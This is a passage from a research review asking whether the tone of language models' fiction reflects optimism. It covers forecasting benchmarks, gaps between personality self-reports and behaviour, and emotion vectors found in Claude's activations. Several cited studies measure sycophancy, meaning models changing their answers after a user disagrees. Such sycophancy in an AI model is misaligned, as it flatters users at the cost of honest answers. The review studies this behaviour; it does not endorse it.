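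The base scores for these two Llama models are less reliable because only about 60 per cent of their answers were in a usable format, but the shifts are large and all go in the same direction within each family. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's developers put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness and robustness, but they haven't tested this. Post-training can evidently raise or lower Skew, whatever it measures, so making a model into an assistant doesn't always make its forecasts more optimistic.

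### Whether stories and forecasts agree

No published study seems to have given the same models both a story task and a forecasting test like OptimismBench. A few models appear in separate studies, but their results don't agree well.

Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest CSI optimism score of the six models in both English and Chinese, yet its post-trained version has a clearly positive Skew. The effects of post-training don't match either. In the story continuations that Li and colleagues collected, post-training reduced conflict and surprise for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. In OptimismBench, it raised Skew for the same Llama model and lowered it for a smaller Qwen2.5 model. These mismatches make it less likely that story tone and forecasts have a simple shared cause. They don't prove that the two are unrelated, because less conflict isn't the same as more optimism and Skew has its own faults.

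In a third kind of test, models explain ambiguous events. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight models 604 short accounts of social encounters in which somebody's behaviour could have several explanations. A judge model classified about 30 per cent of the models' explanations as negative and 18 per cent as positive, with most of the rest neutral. But explanations that reflected on the person telling the story were more often positive (18 per cent) than negative (10 per cent).

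The models' responses were rather gloomy about the event but kind to the narrator, which could reflect tact as much as outlook. The share of negative explanations rose to 39 per cent when the narrator mentioned symptoms of depression. A label such as "optimistic" also depends on the test. When the narrator didn't mention such symptoms, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest share of negative explanations of the eight models, at 40 per cent, even though it tied for the second-highest Skew in OptimismBench.

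The comparison would be much better if the stories and forecasts used the same situations. For example, a prompt could describe a founder whose company has enough money for six more months. The model would continue this as a story in one conversation and estimate the company's chance of survival in another. If the company survives in 80 of 100 stories but the model estimates a 40 per cent chance, the higher survival rate in the stories probably comes from a storytelling convention.

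The stories could still be useful evidence under such a convention. If another model writes 60 rescues and forecasts 20 per cent, both of its numbers are lower, so the stories correctly indicate which model makes the gloomier forecast. The important test is whether the two numbers correlate across many models. With six models, the correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and with 16 it has to exceed about 0.50.

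### What models report and what they do

Self-reports are a poor guide to what models do, so asking a model whether it's an optimist isn't a reliable way to check what its stories suggest. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another measured sycophancy by whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

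Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score (a coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on its sycophancy (0.03). Likewise, a "pessimist" prompt could easily change a model's answers to an optimism questionnaire without changing its forecasts.

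*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found that chatbots' self-reports differed from the personalities people perceived when talking to them.

Part of the trouble may be that broad traits don't predict specific acts well in people either. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, which is in the range found in people. Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing under the same conditions.

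Much of the link disappeared when the task took place in a new conversation. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. A model that can see its earlier answers may act consistently with them, as Kocielnik and colleagues argue happened with sycophancy. The models' sycophantic behaviour in one setting was also unrelated to that in the other, so there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to predict.

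Researchers should collect stories, forecasts and questionnaire answers in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model that has just described itself as hopeful may write a hopeful story because the word "hopeful" is still in the text it is continuing. Researchers should also establish that the tone of a model's stories is stable before looking for something that predicts it.

### Emotion representations inside the model

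Another approach is to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from 171 emotion words, including "optimistic", "hopeful" and "gloomy". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations, skipping the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. If μₑ is the average activation for emotion *e*, and there are *K* emotions, the emotion vector is

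*v*ₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_K) / *K*

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral conversations. The result is a direction in the model's activations. The further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the emotion at that moment.

These vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The vectors also affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, the model became more likely to prefer that activity. Strengthening "hostile" had the opposite effect.

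The vectors track the emotion that matters at a given point in the text, whoever has it, so a "gloomy" vector does not reveal a gloomy author behind a dark story. High activation of "sad" during Cassandra's meeting with the ghosts would show that the model represents the scene as sad, which any competent writer of the scene would need to do. Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison fits fiction well, since an actor can play despair convincingly without feeling it.

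Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which an introduction described a speaker's emotion but the speaker didn't express it. In some, the speaker was writing a story. A classifier trained on the activations identified the emotion in 76 per cent of the story-writing cases, compared with about 7 per cent expected from guessing among 15 emotions.

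When the researchers ran the classifier on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it may not detect a writer's internal mood. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed, but there is currently no internal measure of such a state that could confirm one inferred from a story.

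Post-training changed the emotions represented just before the assistant's replies. Compared with the base model, the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher activation for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lower activation for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave low estimates of success in OptimismBench, but it is a different model, so this shift may not explain them. Neither study measured the tone of the models' fiction.

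Generated stories can also skew the emotion vectors built from them. If a model sets most of its hopeful stories at dawn, the "hopeful" vector may partly represent dawn. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) has two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of emotion stories, then runs both sets through both models to see how much it matters which model wrote the stories. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses stories written by one model, Claude Opus 4.5, to build emotion vectors for another, Llama 3.1 8B.

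### Tests for a story measure

To show that a model has a stable habit in fiction, a story measure should meet these conditions:

- The model's average tone stays about the same with new seed words, reworded prompts and several stories per prompt at an ordinary temperature.
- Differences between models remain when all of them write from the same prompts and an independent judge scores the stories.
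- The tone doesn't depend on one favourite genre, or on the model treating the seed words as a hint.
- The model can write convincing happy and sad stories when asked, so that its usual tone isn't just the only one it does well.

Meeting these conditions would justify a claim such as "this model's stories usually end well", which is already useful to anyone choosing a model for fiction. Calling the model optimistic would require two more things. First, the score should depend on how events turn out rather than on a story's average mood. Second, models whose stories turn out better should also give higher odds of success for similar situations in separate conversations, using a scoring method that separates optimism from inflated answers.

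An experiment could then test whether stories and forecasts have a common cause. Researchers could train one copy of a model to forecast lower odds of success, using no fiction, and train a second copy on the same number of forecasts, chosen to leave its average odds unchanged. Both copies would then write stories from the same neutral prompts. If only the first copy's characters failed more often than before, that would be good evidence that the model's expectations affect its fiction. If the first copy forecast lower odds but its stories stayed the same, the stories' usual tone would be better described as a storytelling habit.
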